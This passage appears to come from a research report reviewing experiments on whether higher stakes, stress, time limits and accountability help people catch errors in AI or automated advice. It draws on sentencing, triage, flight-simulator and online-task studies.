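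In *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024) gave a group of men both tests before asking them to make decisions with uncertain outcomes. Stressed men chose the options with better long-term rewards less often and adjusted less to risk. A reviewer who reacted the same way might prefer whatever settled the case soonest, which could mean accepting a recommendation unchecked.

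Pooled evidence gives less reason to expect such a reaction. *Delay discounting* is the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis, combined 14 effects and found that stressed people were on average 0.18 standard deviations less patient. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 standard deviations less patient to 0.20 more patient, so the average effect could be moderate, absent or slightly in the other direction. The results also varied more than chance would explain. Patience fell by an average of 0.88 standard deviations in two studies that used purely physical stressors, but that estimate was also very uncertain because there were so few studies.

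Experiments on stress and financial choices can't show whether a frightened nurse gets worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Even if we knew precisely how stress affects delay discounting, we would learn little about error detection, because someone who takes £10 today over £12 next month is expressing a preference, not making a mistake as a reviewer does when accepting a wrong score.

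Pressure can make highly skilled people perform worse, at least in physical tasks. Camerer and Hogarth note that professional basketball players make a significantly smaller share of their free throws in playoff games than in the regular season. Psychologists usually explain such choking by saying that pressure makes people consciously control a movement they normally perform without thinking. Pressure might similarly affect an experienced radiologist who recognises a fracture at a glance, but free throws are too different from diagnosis for this evidence to show whether it does.

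### The inverted U

Many discussions of pressure rely on the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that performance improves as arousal rises to some ideal level and worsens beyond it. If the law applied to AI review, moderately serious consequences would improve a reviewer's judgement and catastrophic ones would impair it.

The Yerkes-Dodson law takes its name from a 1908 animal experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson. The animals had to learn which of two areas was safe and which would give them an electric shock. According to Ariely and colleagues' summary, they learned fastest when the shocks were of intermediate strength. Yerkes and Dodson also varied how hard it was to tell the areas apart, and when it was easy, stronger shocks produced faster learning. They measured how quickly animals learned a new habit under punishment, not arousal or how well a trained individual used an existing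 skill. Applying the result to a doctor with 20 years' experience therefore requires several assumptions that the experiment didn't test.

Later findings on rewards fit the curve only partly. In India, a tenfold increase in the reward made almost no difference, and a further tenfold increase made performance much worse. The rise that the law predicts at lower levels did not appear. In Nairobi, most scores did not change detectably.

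The law is also hard to refute, because its supporters can place the ideal level of arousal almost anywhere. Ariely and colleagues expected high rewards to improve scores on the two games that mainly required concentration. When scores fell instead, they suggested that such games might have a higher ideal level and that the top reward had pushed players past even that. This may be true, but the same reasoning could explain almost any result. To test the law on reviewers, researchers would need at least three levels of pressure, a separate measure of arousal, and a prediction of where performance should peak.

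### Vivid detail and neglected probabilities

People who worry that "sensationalism" distorts decisions may mean gruesome detail, an emotional tone, heavy news coverage or a very bad outcome, and researchers have no settled measure of it. The narrower term *vividness effect* refers to the influence of shocking or emotive detail beyond its value as evidence. A photograph of a wound might rightly change a juror's mind if it shows that the victim was lying down. If a written report has already established that, any further change caused by the photograph is a vividness effect.

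Experimenters can isolate the effect of vividness by giving everyone the same facts and varying only how they are presented. *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection* (Philippe and Ouss, 2017) describes a 1994 experiment by Ogloff and Vidmar with mock jurors, people who judge an invented or past case for research. Some watched televised excerpts of testimony from victims of sexual abuse, and others received less emotional accounts. Those who saw the testimony chose prison sentences 30% longer. Mock jurors may, however, indulge their feelings more freely than people who know that a defendant will serve the sentence.

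Vivid outcomes may also lead to probability neglect, in which people respond to how terrible an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Suppose the nurse's ideal override threshold is again 10%. She thinks one patient's score has a 2% chance of being wrong and another's has a 30% chance, so she should accept the first and override the second. But if she bases her decision on the image of a man collapsing in the waiting room, she may override both.

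Probability neglect is worse for her patients than a low override threshold. A reviewer with a low threshold still overrides the most suspicious recommendations first. A reviewer who ignores probability no longer uses her own suspicions, so she catches fewer errors and also accepts less advice. Comparing how she handled the 2% and 30% cases would show which problem she has, whereas counting her overrides would not.

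### Crime news and prison sentences

French courts provide an unusually good test of how vivid information affects real decisions. Philippe and Ouss matched 16,342 criminal cases from 2004 to 2010 with the subjects of the 8 p.m. news on France's two main television channels. They counted stories about crimes unrelated to the trial, which gave jurors no evidence about the defendant. Courts set trial dates months in advance, so chance largely determined whether a verdict followed a night of crime news. Defendants and offences were similar whether or not the verdict followed such news.

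At the time, nine lay jurors and three professional judges decided these cases together. Sentences were 86 days longer on average when at least one crime story had appeared the evening before, an increase of 2.4% on an average sentence of around ten years. The courts usually sentenced in whole years, and Philippe and Ouss point out that this increase is equivalent to one defendant in four receiving an extra year.

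Several checks suggest that the news caused the increase. Stories broadcast the day after a verdict, or two or more days before it, had no relation to the sentence. News about natural disasters, strikes or unemployment had no effect, which makes a general bad mood a less likely explanation. In a separate national survey, people were more likely to say they felt unsafe in their neighbourhood the day after crime news, and this effect also faded quickly.

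The same courts became more lenient after stories about miscarriages of justice, with sentences about 40 days shorter for each story. At least three-quarters of those stories concerned one scandal, the Outreau case, in which courts had wrongly convicted about a dozen people of sexually abusing children. The result is therefore less general, but it suggests that shocking news draws people's attention to whichever error it concerns and does not always make them more severe.

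Crime news did not change how often juries convicted. Philippe and Ouss had records of acquittals for only 25 counties, where juries acquitted in fewer than 8% of trials. They suggest that the news may have changed how serious a crime seemed but not how strong the evidence looked. Another possible explanation is that jurors voted only once on guilt but voted repeatedly on the sentence until a majority agreed, so each juror had more chances to influence the sentence.

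### Whether professionals resist

Philippe and Ouss found no such effect where professional judges sat without a jury. In trials for the most serious offences that don't require a jury, the estimated effect of crime news was less than 0.4% of the average sentence. These offences were less serious than those that juries heard, so the difference may come from the cases rather than the judges.

Philippe and Ouss could make a closer comparison among minors accused of serious crimes, because professionals alone tried those who were under 16 at the time of the crime, while courts with jurors tried those aged 16 and 17. Crime news lengthened the older group's sentences but had no detectable effect on the younger group's. The samples were small, with 1,842 defendants in the jury courts and 2,212 in the juvenile courts, and whether the difference in the effect of news is statistically significant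 depends on how Philippe and Ouss measure coverage. In the abstract of the version published in 2018, they conclude that professional experience and expertise "mitigate the effect of irrelevant external information".

Other evidence suggests that expertise doesn't fully protect people from irrelevant influences. Philippe and Ouss cite a study by Eren and Mocan in which judges gave juveniles sentences 35 days (6%) longer after the football team of the judge's old university unexpectedly lost. They also cite laboratory experiments in which an irrelevant suggested sentence shifted the sentences chosen by both legal professionals and lay people by 20% to 33%.

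French prosecutors, who are career officials, did respond to the news. *Breaking News* (Stricot, 2025) examined 792,802 cases of sexual or intimate partner violence from 2012 to 2019. Each additional television story about crimes against women made prosecutors 0.54 percentage points less likely to dismiss a case the following week. They normally prosecuted 23% of such cases, so prosecutions rose by about 2.3%, or roughly 260 a year. Judges' convictions and sentences did not change.

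The effect was strongest in cases where prosecutors had the most discretion, and it appeared only after the #MeToo movement began in 2017. Both emotional stories, such as victims' testimony, and stories that criticised the police or courts had an effect. Stricot thinks the likely causes are a brief emotional reaction and concern about public scrutiny. In this report's terms, the first is vividness and the second is closer to accountability. Judges and prosecutors also make different decisions at different stages, so the contrast between them need not mean that judges are better at ignoring the news.

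Stricot argues that the increase in prosecutions probably corrected a mistake, even though the news had no bearing on the evidence in each case. If prosecutors had started to take weak cases to court, a smaller share of prosecutions should have ended in conviction. But cases prosecuted after news coverage led to conviction as often as others did, and about 94% of all prosecuted cases ended in conviction. However, the extra prosecutions made up only about one in 43 of those that followed a story. Even if half of them had failed to end in conviction, the conviction rate for prosecutions that followed a story would have fallen by about one percentage point, which could be hard to detect.

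### What carries over to reviewing AI advice

The results on effort should apply fairly directly to reviewers. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, higher pay reduced overreliance, which fits the older finding that pay helps when a person can already do the task and mainly needs a reason to be diligent. Reviewers who lack the knowledge to judge a recommendation are more like the Nairobi students, who spent minutes longer on the base-rate problems without becoming measurably more accurate.

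Reviewers also need to account for base rates. In the mammogram problem, 1% of women have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who do and 9.6% of those who don't. Suppose that 1% of the triage software's scores are wrong, and that the nurse feels uneasy about 80% of the wrong scores and 9.6% of the right ones. In 1,000 scores, she will feel uneasy about 8 wrong ones and 95 right ones. Only about 8% of the scores that make her uneasy are wrong, which is below the 10% threshold in the earlier example, so she should accept them. In Nairobi, even students who stood to earn more than a month's income usually got this calculation wrong, and they tended to guess too high. A reviewer with the same bias would override too much good advice, and more severe consequences would not help her do the calculation.

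Unlike laboratory studies that use bonuses, the French studies concern decisions about real people's liberty. But those decisions had equally severe consequences on days without crime news, so the studies measure the effect of being reminded of severe outcomes, not the effect of severity. There is also no correct sentence length to compare against, so Philippe and Ouss could show that irrelevant news changed sentences, but not whether it made the courts more or less accurate. Similarly, a nurse who hears on the way to work that a patient elsewhere died after software rated him safe might override more scores that day, but nobody could say whether her patients were better off without knowing which scores were right.

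Almost none of the people in these studies received a recommendation. The closest exception is an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which Camerer and Hogarth describe. Participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted which of them had won honours. Some participants received a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, along with a warning that it was hard to beat. Those who earned nothing for accuracy mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. A study of bond ratings found the same pattern. Wanting to be right apparently made people trust their own judgment more, even though they would have done better by following the formula.

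A difference of three percentage points in an experiment with a 10-cent prize is weak evidence about life-and-death decisions. The participants also had to apply the formula themselves, whereas a reviewer usually receives a finished answer that she can accept with a click. That option could change how people respond to pressure, because a frightened reviewer can adopt the number of years on the screen, while a juror without advice has to choose one. Testing whether stressed people do this requires experiments that include the advice.

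## Experiments that raise the stakes of AI-assisted decisions

A few research teams have given people AI advice and varied how much they stood to gain or lose depending on their answers. These experiments come closest to testing whether higher stakes help reviewers tell good advice from bad, although most used small sums of money and none put a real patient or defendant at risk. Some found that people with more at stake followed wrong advice more often, while others found that they followed it less often.

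### Where people deferred more

In the experiment with the imaginary bone disease, 28 people read that the disease was life-threatening and 24 read that it was mild. Johnson expected the first group to diagnose more accurately, follow wrong advice less often, trust the AI less and take longer. The first group did spend longer on each AI-assisted diagnosis, but none of the other predictions came true. These participants were no more accurate overall, and they gave more wrong answers on the images that the AI had misdiagnosed.

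The AI was right on 28 of the 40 images. Johnson had trained it on creatures in a narrow range of positions and then tested it on a wider range, which cut its accuracy from about 90% to 69%. Medical software can fail in the same way when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data.

The bonus gave the raised-stakes group a particularly strong reason to look for these failures. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time. In the low-stakes group, that person would have earned £1.00 of the promised £1.50, because the bonus shrank gradually between 75% accuracy and 60%. In the raised-stakes group, they would have earned nothing, because the £4.50 bonus fell to zero by 75%. Participants could also notice how often the AI failed, since it was wrong on 6 of the 20 practice images and Johnson showed them the right answers to those.

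But the evidence that higher stakes increased overreliance is thin. The effect was small to medium (r = 0.27), which with 52 people gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Median relative self-reliance, or keeping a right answer against wrong advice, was 42% in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes group. This effect was also 0.27, with a p-value just over the threshold (0.054), and each person's score was based on at most 12 images. Relative AI reliance was 61% in the low-stakes group and 67% in the high-stakes group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

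The two medians add up to 103% for the low-stakes group and 100% for the raised-stakes group. By this rough test, neither group could tell good advice from bad. If the higher stakes had any effect, they probably made people defer a little more to good and bad advice alike.

It is also unclear whether the raised-stakes group felt that more was at stake. When Johnson asked how important the diagnoses were, the median answer in both groups was 5 out of 5. The groups may still have differed, since so many answers at the top of the scale could have hidden a difference. Even if they did, we couldn't tell whether the story, the money or the harder target was the cause.

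Johnson also concluded that people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The estimates support a weaker claim. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer multiplied the odds of holding on to a right answer by 3.09. In the raised-stakes group, the model multiplies that figure by a further 0.32:

$$3.09 \times 0.32 \approx 0.99$$

An odds ratio of 0.99 means almost no relationship. If the low-stakes group is the model's baseline, as its labels suggest, thinking longer was associated with better resistance to wrong advice when little was at stake, but with almost no change when more was at stake. One possible reason is that participants under higher stakes spent the extra time worrying rather than checking. Johnson suggests that participants found the images too complex to be sure of their own judgement, and that pressure then led them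 to share responsibility with the AI. The experiment did not test either explanation.

### Two versions of the hotel-review experiment

Haduong and Smith (2024) reached nearly opposite conclusions in two versions of the same paper. The first, from October 2024, was titled *Raising the Stakes: Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, and the second has the more neutral title *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

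In the first version's main experiment, online workers judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, then saw an AI system's verdict and judged again. The AI was wrong about half the time. Haduong and Smith recruited 161 people but dropped nearly half, for reasons such as failing an attention check. Of the rest, 40 received fixed pay. The other 45 could lose 80 cents from a $2 bonus for each error on half of the reviews, and 10 cents from a $1 bonus for each error on the other half.

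When the AI was right, people facing the larger loss corrected their own mistakes more often than people on fixed pay did (p = 0.008). The reported effect size was only 0.023, which is close to zero and hard to reconcile with such a low p-value in a sample of this size. When the AI was wrong, people facing the larger loss kept their right answers about as often as people on fixed pay did (p = 0.995), while people facing the smaller loss kept them less often. The claim that high stakes helped people discount bad advice therefore depends on comparing large losses with small ones, not with fixed pay.

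Accuracy was close to chance in both groups, at 48% with fixed pay and 49% with money at stake. Participants with money at stake changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the AI's advice, compared with 11.6% for those with fixed pay. Following the advice more often did not help them because the AI was wrong half of the time.

For the second version, Haduong and Smith tested 302 people from a different recruitment platform. Some of the reviews carried an 80-cent loss for each error, and others had a 30-second limit. Participants saw the AI's verdict alone, with highlights on the words behind it, or with a short explanation that ChatGPT had written. The threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over their first judgement and 10% longer over the advice, but it had no consistent benefit:

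| Explanation | Correcting one's own error when the AI was right | Keeping one's own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Worse |
| Highlighted words | Better | No change |
| Text from ChatGPT | Worse | Worse |

The improvement with highlights was partly a recovery. Without pressure, people who saw highlights used good advice less than people who saw no explanation, perhaps because the software highlighted uninformative words such as "is". Under the threat of a loss, people who saw highlights used good advice more, but no more than people who saw no explanation and faced no pressure.

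In a statistical model of all the results, pressure lowered relative self-reliance by 4.3 percentage points (p < 0.001) and overall accuracy by 1.6 points (p = 0.007). Pressure is a single variable in the model, so the model can't separate the effect of the money from that of the time limit. Haduong and Smith describe the money's effect as minor and the time limit's as strong.

The versions differed in several ways, including sample size, recruitment platform, explanations and time limit, any of which could have changed the results. But their results differ less than the first title suggests, because the threat of a loss didn't make people better than usual at resisting wrong advice in either version.

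### Where people deferred less

Two much larger projects support the finding from Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments that higher pay reduced overreliance. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven problems with tempting wrong answers, similar to the bat-and-ball problem from the Nairobi experiment. Most participants could consult ChatGPT in a window within the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short rationale each time.

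Their first study, which did not vary the stakes, shows how strongly this advice affected people. Among 359 participants, those without the assistant got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, even though they opened the chat on only about half of the problems. The assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

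People who consulted the assistant adopted its wrong answers about 80% of the time. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting answers anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the assistant misled people.

In Shaw and Nave's third study, 238 of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they were right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

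| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the assistant was accurate | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed accurate advice after asking for it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after asking for it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often and followed slightly more of the accurate advice. Since both kinds of error fell, they must have become better at telling wrong advice from accurate advice. The rejection rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3 without the bonus and feedback and 1.2 with them. These estimates are rough because they pool many people and cover only the problems on which people chose to ask for advice.

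Wrong advice still lowered accuracy among people who received the bonus and feedback. They got 64.2% of problems right without the assistant but only 45.5% when it was wrong, a gap of 19 percentage points. In the other group the gap was 12 points. Each person answered only one problem without the assistant, so the two gaps are too imprecise to show that the bonus and feedback made wrong advice more harmful.

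Shaw and Nave always combined the money with feedback, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Someone who learns that an answer was wrong also learns that the assistant is fallible and that an obvious answer may be wrong. With both money and feedback, accuracy without the assistant rose by 22 points, whereas in Nairobi a hundredfold increase in the bonus raised accuracy on similar problems by 10 points. The participants were different, but the comparison suggests that feedback accounted for much of the improvement. The result is therefore less informative about the triage nurse, who may never find out what happened to a patient she sent to the waiting room.

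*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested money on its own. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The study used these questions because language models tend to invent answers to them. In the groups with stakes, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. The advice came from wrong answers that a language model had produced earlier.

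| Share of questions answered correctly | People | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: advice on request | 812 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3: advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | 843 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4: advice always shown | 853 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

In all three studies, people with AI advice were more accurate when money was at stake, but they were still far less accurate than people without advice. When advice was optional, people with money at stake asked for it less often. On average, they requested it on 4.93 of six questions instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Study 3. In Study 4, people could not avoid seeing the advice, so those with money at stake must have disregarded it more often.

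Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. But people without AI had the same financial reason to search, and in Studies 3 and 4 money did not make them more accurate. Searching is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

People with AI advice rarely admitted that they did not know, even when guessing cost them money. In Study 3, participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing by declining to answer. Those without AI got 27% of the questions right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, losing an average of about 3 cents over the six questions. Those with AI got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of about 36 cents.

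Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three studies supported this. Although the accuracy findings came from exploratory analyses, the same improvement appeared in three separate samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, these studies can't show whether money made people better at detecting errors. All the advice was wrong, so rejecting it was always sensible. Someone who distrusted everything the AI produced would score just as well as someone who had learned to recognise its mistakes. If the advice had usually been right, the distrustful person would have rejected a lot of good advice and might have lost money.

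### Paying people to work without the AI

An employer can also change what reviewers earn money for, without offering them more. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants could accept the AI's label or choose a label themselves, which took longer. Participants could earn at most £1.80 from the task under each of the three pay schemes.

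| | Standard pay | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself correctly | None | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's label without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right on photographs that people judge better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's label without trying to solve the problem, but their effects on accuracy were much smaller. Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy and the general bonus significantly reduced it, but their results look far less certain than their statistics imply. The targeted bonus improved overall accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size would normally give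 a t-value of about 0.5, well below the 2 or so needed for significance, but they report 5.04. The weights in their analysis may have made the sample appear much larger than it was. The gain was larger on photographs that people judge better than the AI, at 0.25 standard deviations, but that would not normally be significant in groups this small either.

The bonuses also encouraged people to claim credit for work they had not done. With a bonus on every photograph, people chose to solve the problem and then gave the AI's answer in 45.4% of decisions, compared with 17.3% under standard pay. Some of them will have reached the same answer honestly, and a group that solved more photographs itself would have more such cases. But several participants admitted choosing to solve problems just to collect the bonus.

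In Holstein and colleagues' model of effort, higher stakes make people less tempted to accept advice without checking it. Their experiment does not test this, because the maximum pay never changed, but it shows that people can rely on an AI much less without becoming much more accurate. If a hospital rewarded nurses for disagreeing with its triage software, they would disagree more often, but patients might be no safer.

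### Thirty seconds to decide

Two of these teams also tested a 30-second limit. In Shaw and Nave's second study, 228 people had 30 seconds for each problem and 257 had as long as they liked. The limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on problems without the assistant, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on problems with it. Shaw and Nave counted a problem as wrong if the person ran out of time, so some of this loss comes from missing answers rather than bad judgement.

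The time limit did not make people noticeably more likely to accept wrong advice. Those who consulted the assistant under the limit followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a limit. They followed accurate advice 67.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% without a limit, although the difference in size between the two decreases could be due to chance. People under time pressure opened the chat on about half of the problems, slightly less often than people with unlimited time.

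The time limit seems to have most damaged people's ability to find a better answer. Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies and looked at cases in which someone had asked for advice and received a wrong answer. Under time pressure, people rejected the advice and then answered correctly in 6.2% of these cases, a drop of about 12 percentage points. They rejected the advice but still answered wrongly in 13.8%, a rise of about 8 points. Similarly, a nurse with a full waiting room might correctly suspect that a score is wrong but not have time to work out what it should be.

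In Haduong and Smith's second version, the time limit reduced both kinds of appropriate reliance for people who saw the highlights or the ChatGPT explanations. When there was no explanation, it mainly reduced people's ability to resist wrong advice. The limit rarely forced people to stop. They took about 20 seconds on average with the limit and 30 seconds without it, so most could have worked at their normal pace. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". Haduong and Smith compare this to choking under pressure and suggest that anxiety about the clock made people hurry.

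The results may differ because of the tasks. On Shaw and Nave's problems, people in a hurry could always fall back on a quick answer of their own, even if it was usually wrong. On the hotel reviews, people had little idea which reviews were fake, so accepting the AI's verdict was the easiest way to finish.

### Why the results conflict

The table leaves out the time limits where it can, and compares people who had more at stake with people who had less.

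| Experiment | People | What raised the stakes | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | 52 | Larger bonus, harder target and a deadly disease | Probably more |
| Haduong and Smith, first version | 85 | Losing 80 cents per error | No clear change |
| Haduong and Smith, second version | 302 | Losing 80 cents per error | More, except with highlights |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | 450 | 20 cents, a lottery and feedback | Less |
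| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2 to 4 | 2,508 | Gaining or losing 10 cents | Less |

The AI was wrong on 30% of Johnson's images, about half of the hotel reviews in the first version, about half of Shaw and Nave's problems, and all of the film questions. Higher stakes reduced deference most clearly where errors were common. People who see many errors have good reason to distrust the AI, and money gives them a reason to act on that distrust. But the error rate can't be the whole explanation, because the hotel reviews and Shaw and Nave's problems had similar error rates and different results. First impressions may also matter. Johnson made the AI's first six recommendations correct, and ten participants in Haduong and Smith's second version said they started relying on the AI after it agreed with their first few judgements.

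**Whether people could check the answer** is the explanation that fits the results best. Anyone can disprove the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem with simple arithmetic, and a patient person can trace a path through a maze. In both cases, extra effort brings better evidence, as the effort account requires. Participants who judged hotel reviews did no better than chance, so thinking harder gave them little extra evidence. Johnson's participants may have had a milder version of the same problem. The film questions are only an apparent exception. Nobody can work out the colour of a uniform by concentrating, but the advice was always wrong, so general distrust was enough to improve people's scores.

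Marcoccia and colleagues reduced deference to AI advice with only money and reminders, so people don't need feedback to reject more advice. But they may need it to reject only the advice that is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third study, participants learned after every problem whether they were right. It is the only experiment in this section in which higher stakes clearly improved error detection.

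Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that the conflict is not explained by whether people could choose to see the AI's advice. Shaw had raised this difference in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, saying that showing people an AI-generated answer is not the same as letting them decide when to consult a live assistant. People who can choose may protect themselves by not asking. But money raised accuracy by similar amounts in both situations. The gain was about 7 percentage points in Study 2 and 5 in Study 3, where people had to request the advice, and about 7 in Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically and the questions and payments were the same. Most reviewers at work are in a situation like Study 4, because their software shows them its recommendation automatically.

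Only Johnson told participants that a wrong answer could kill, and the possible victims were imaginary creatures. In the experiments where people deferred less, the researchers raised the stakes only with money, although Shaw and Nave also gave feedback. Perhaps the thought of causing serious harm makes people want to share responsibility with the AI, while a bonus makes them work harder. But people in Haduong and Smith's second version often deferred more with only money at stake, which counts against this explanation. An experimenter would have to vary the bonus and the story independently to separate their effects.

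With groups of 24 and 28, Johnson had a good chance of detecting only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations. When a study this small finds a significant effect, it often overestimates the effect's size. The evidence that higher stakes can reduce deference comes from thousands of people, so it is much less likely to be due to chance. But those people were answering puzzles and film trivia for a few cents, with an AI that was wrong at least half of the time. The triage nurse's software is probably right far more often, and its mistakes harm someone else.

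## Experiments on accountability, time limits and stress

A triage nurse earns no bonus for being right, but she has a full waiting room, may have to justify her decisions to a senior doctor, and may feel stressed. Researchers have studied each of these pressures in people receiving automated advice. Few of their experiments also varied how much harm a mistake would cause, and in those that did, the harm was always imaginary.

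### Errors with an automated monitor

Much of the evidence on accountability comes from flight simulations that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran in the 1990s with NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the task. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Those with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

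Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for the others, because the aid was usually right.

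The joystick needed constant attention, which may have made these errors more likely. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete for their attention. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map also made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and stronger for commission errors. But the students reported this feeling after the flights, so it may not have caused the errors.

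In another experiment, 144 students flew alone or in pairs, all with the aid. Skitka varied what they learned about checking its instructions:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to make these errors | 2.59 |

Only the training that explained the errors made a significant difference, and it did not reduce omission errors. Nothing else Skitka tried reduced them either. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect, and pairs did no better than people flying alone. The result for pairs is discouraging for rules that add another reviewer, although the co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems. The experiment did not test having reviewers confirm a result separately, which the AI Act requires for biometric matches.

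Skitka also varied the danger in a hypothetical scenario. Seventy students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a twin-engine plane. The computer reported a fire in one engine, but the gauges showed that the other was failing. Students learned how reliable each source was and whether the nearest airport was close or far, then chose which engine to shut down. They generally believed the more reliable source, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

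The threshold account predicts this result. Shutting down the wrong engine is equally bad whichever source misled the pilot, so a longer flight to safety raises the loss equally in either case. The students also had all the evidence, so checking harder could not have improved it. They showed no general preference for the computer, which suggests that people in the simulator followed wrong instructions mainly because they had not looked at the gauges.

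### Answering for the flight

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable. Wilkins (2019) reports in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) specify in *Check the box!* that it worked when people were answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability therefore seems to have made people more attentive to events that the aid missed, which training about errors had not done.

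Wilkins points out that the researcher in the earlier accountability experiments was present and acted as an authority figure. Some of the benefit may have come from having a supervisor nearby. A nurse on a night shift might have to justify her decisions later, but she makes them without a supervisor present.

To test accountability without an authority figure, Wilkins had 40 people play a game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in the player's and partner's separate scores. But those expecting an interview did not feel significantly more prepared to justify their decisions. The groups may have played differently because those who thought nobody was recording their results had little reason to try. How people share resources in a game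 is also weak evidence of whether they can spot wrong advice.

Experienced professionals responded differently from the students in the 2000 experiment. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel simulations with students and commercial pilots. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. The benefit appeared only when the researchers later compared pilots who felt accountable with those who did not.

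That comparison can't show that feeling accountable made the pilots more careful, because a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, whatever an experimenter says. Pilots also expect to answer for their flights at work, so the experimenters' instructions may have added little. Such instructions might also add little for a nurse who already knows she will have to explain a death.

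Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found less automation bias among people who felt accountable, again using two groups and a simulated cockpit. The teams overlap and the studies date from the same year, so these may be the same experiments and should not count as independent confirmation.

Outside aviation, Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, tested 52 students on a simulated combat identification task. In real combat, misidentification can mean killing soldiers on one's own side or failing to recognise an enemy. The students had a decision aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

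Shah and Bliss take this as a sign that accountability can reduce the harm from unreliable automation. The result is promising, but if they divided the students equally among the four combinations of reliability and accountability, each group had only 13 people. The gap between the two aids could also have closed partly because accountable students did worse with the better aid. And when an aid is wrong 40% of the time, people can benefit from distrusting it in general.

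### Being told that one is responsible

Employers may try to create accountability by telling reviewers that the final decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues tested this with people choosing job applicants using a dashboard that summarised the candidates and gave an AI system's recommendations. Some participants received general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision.

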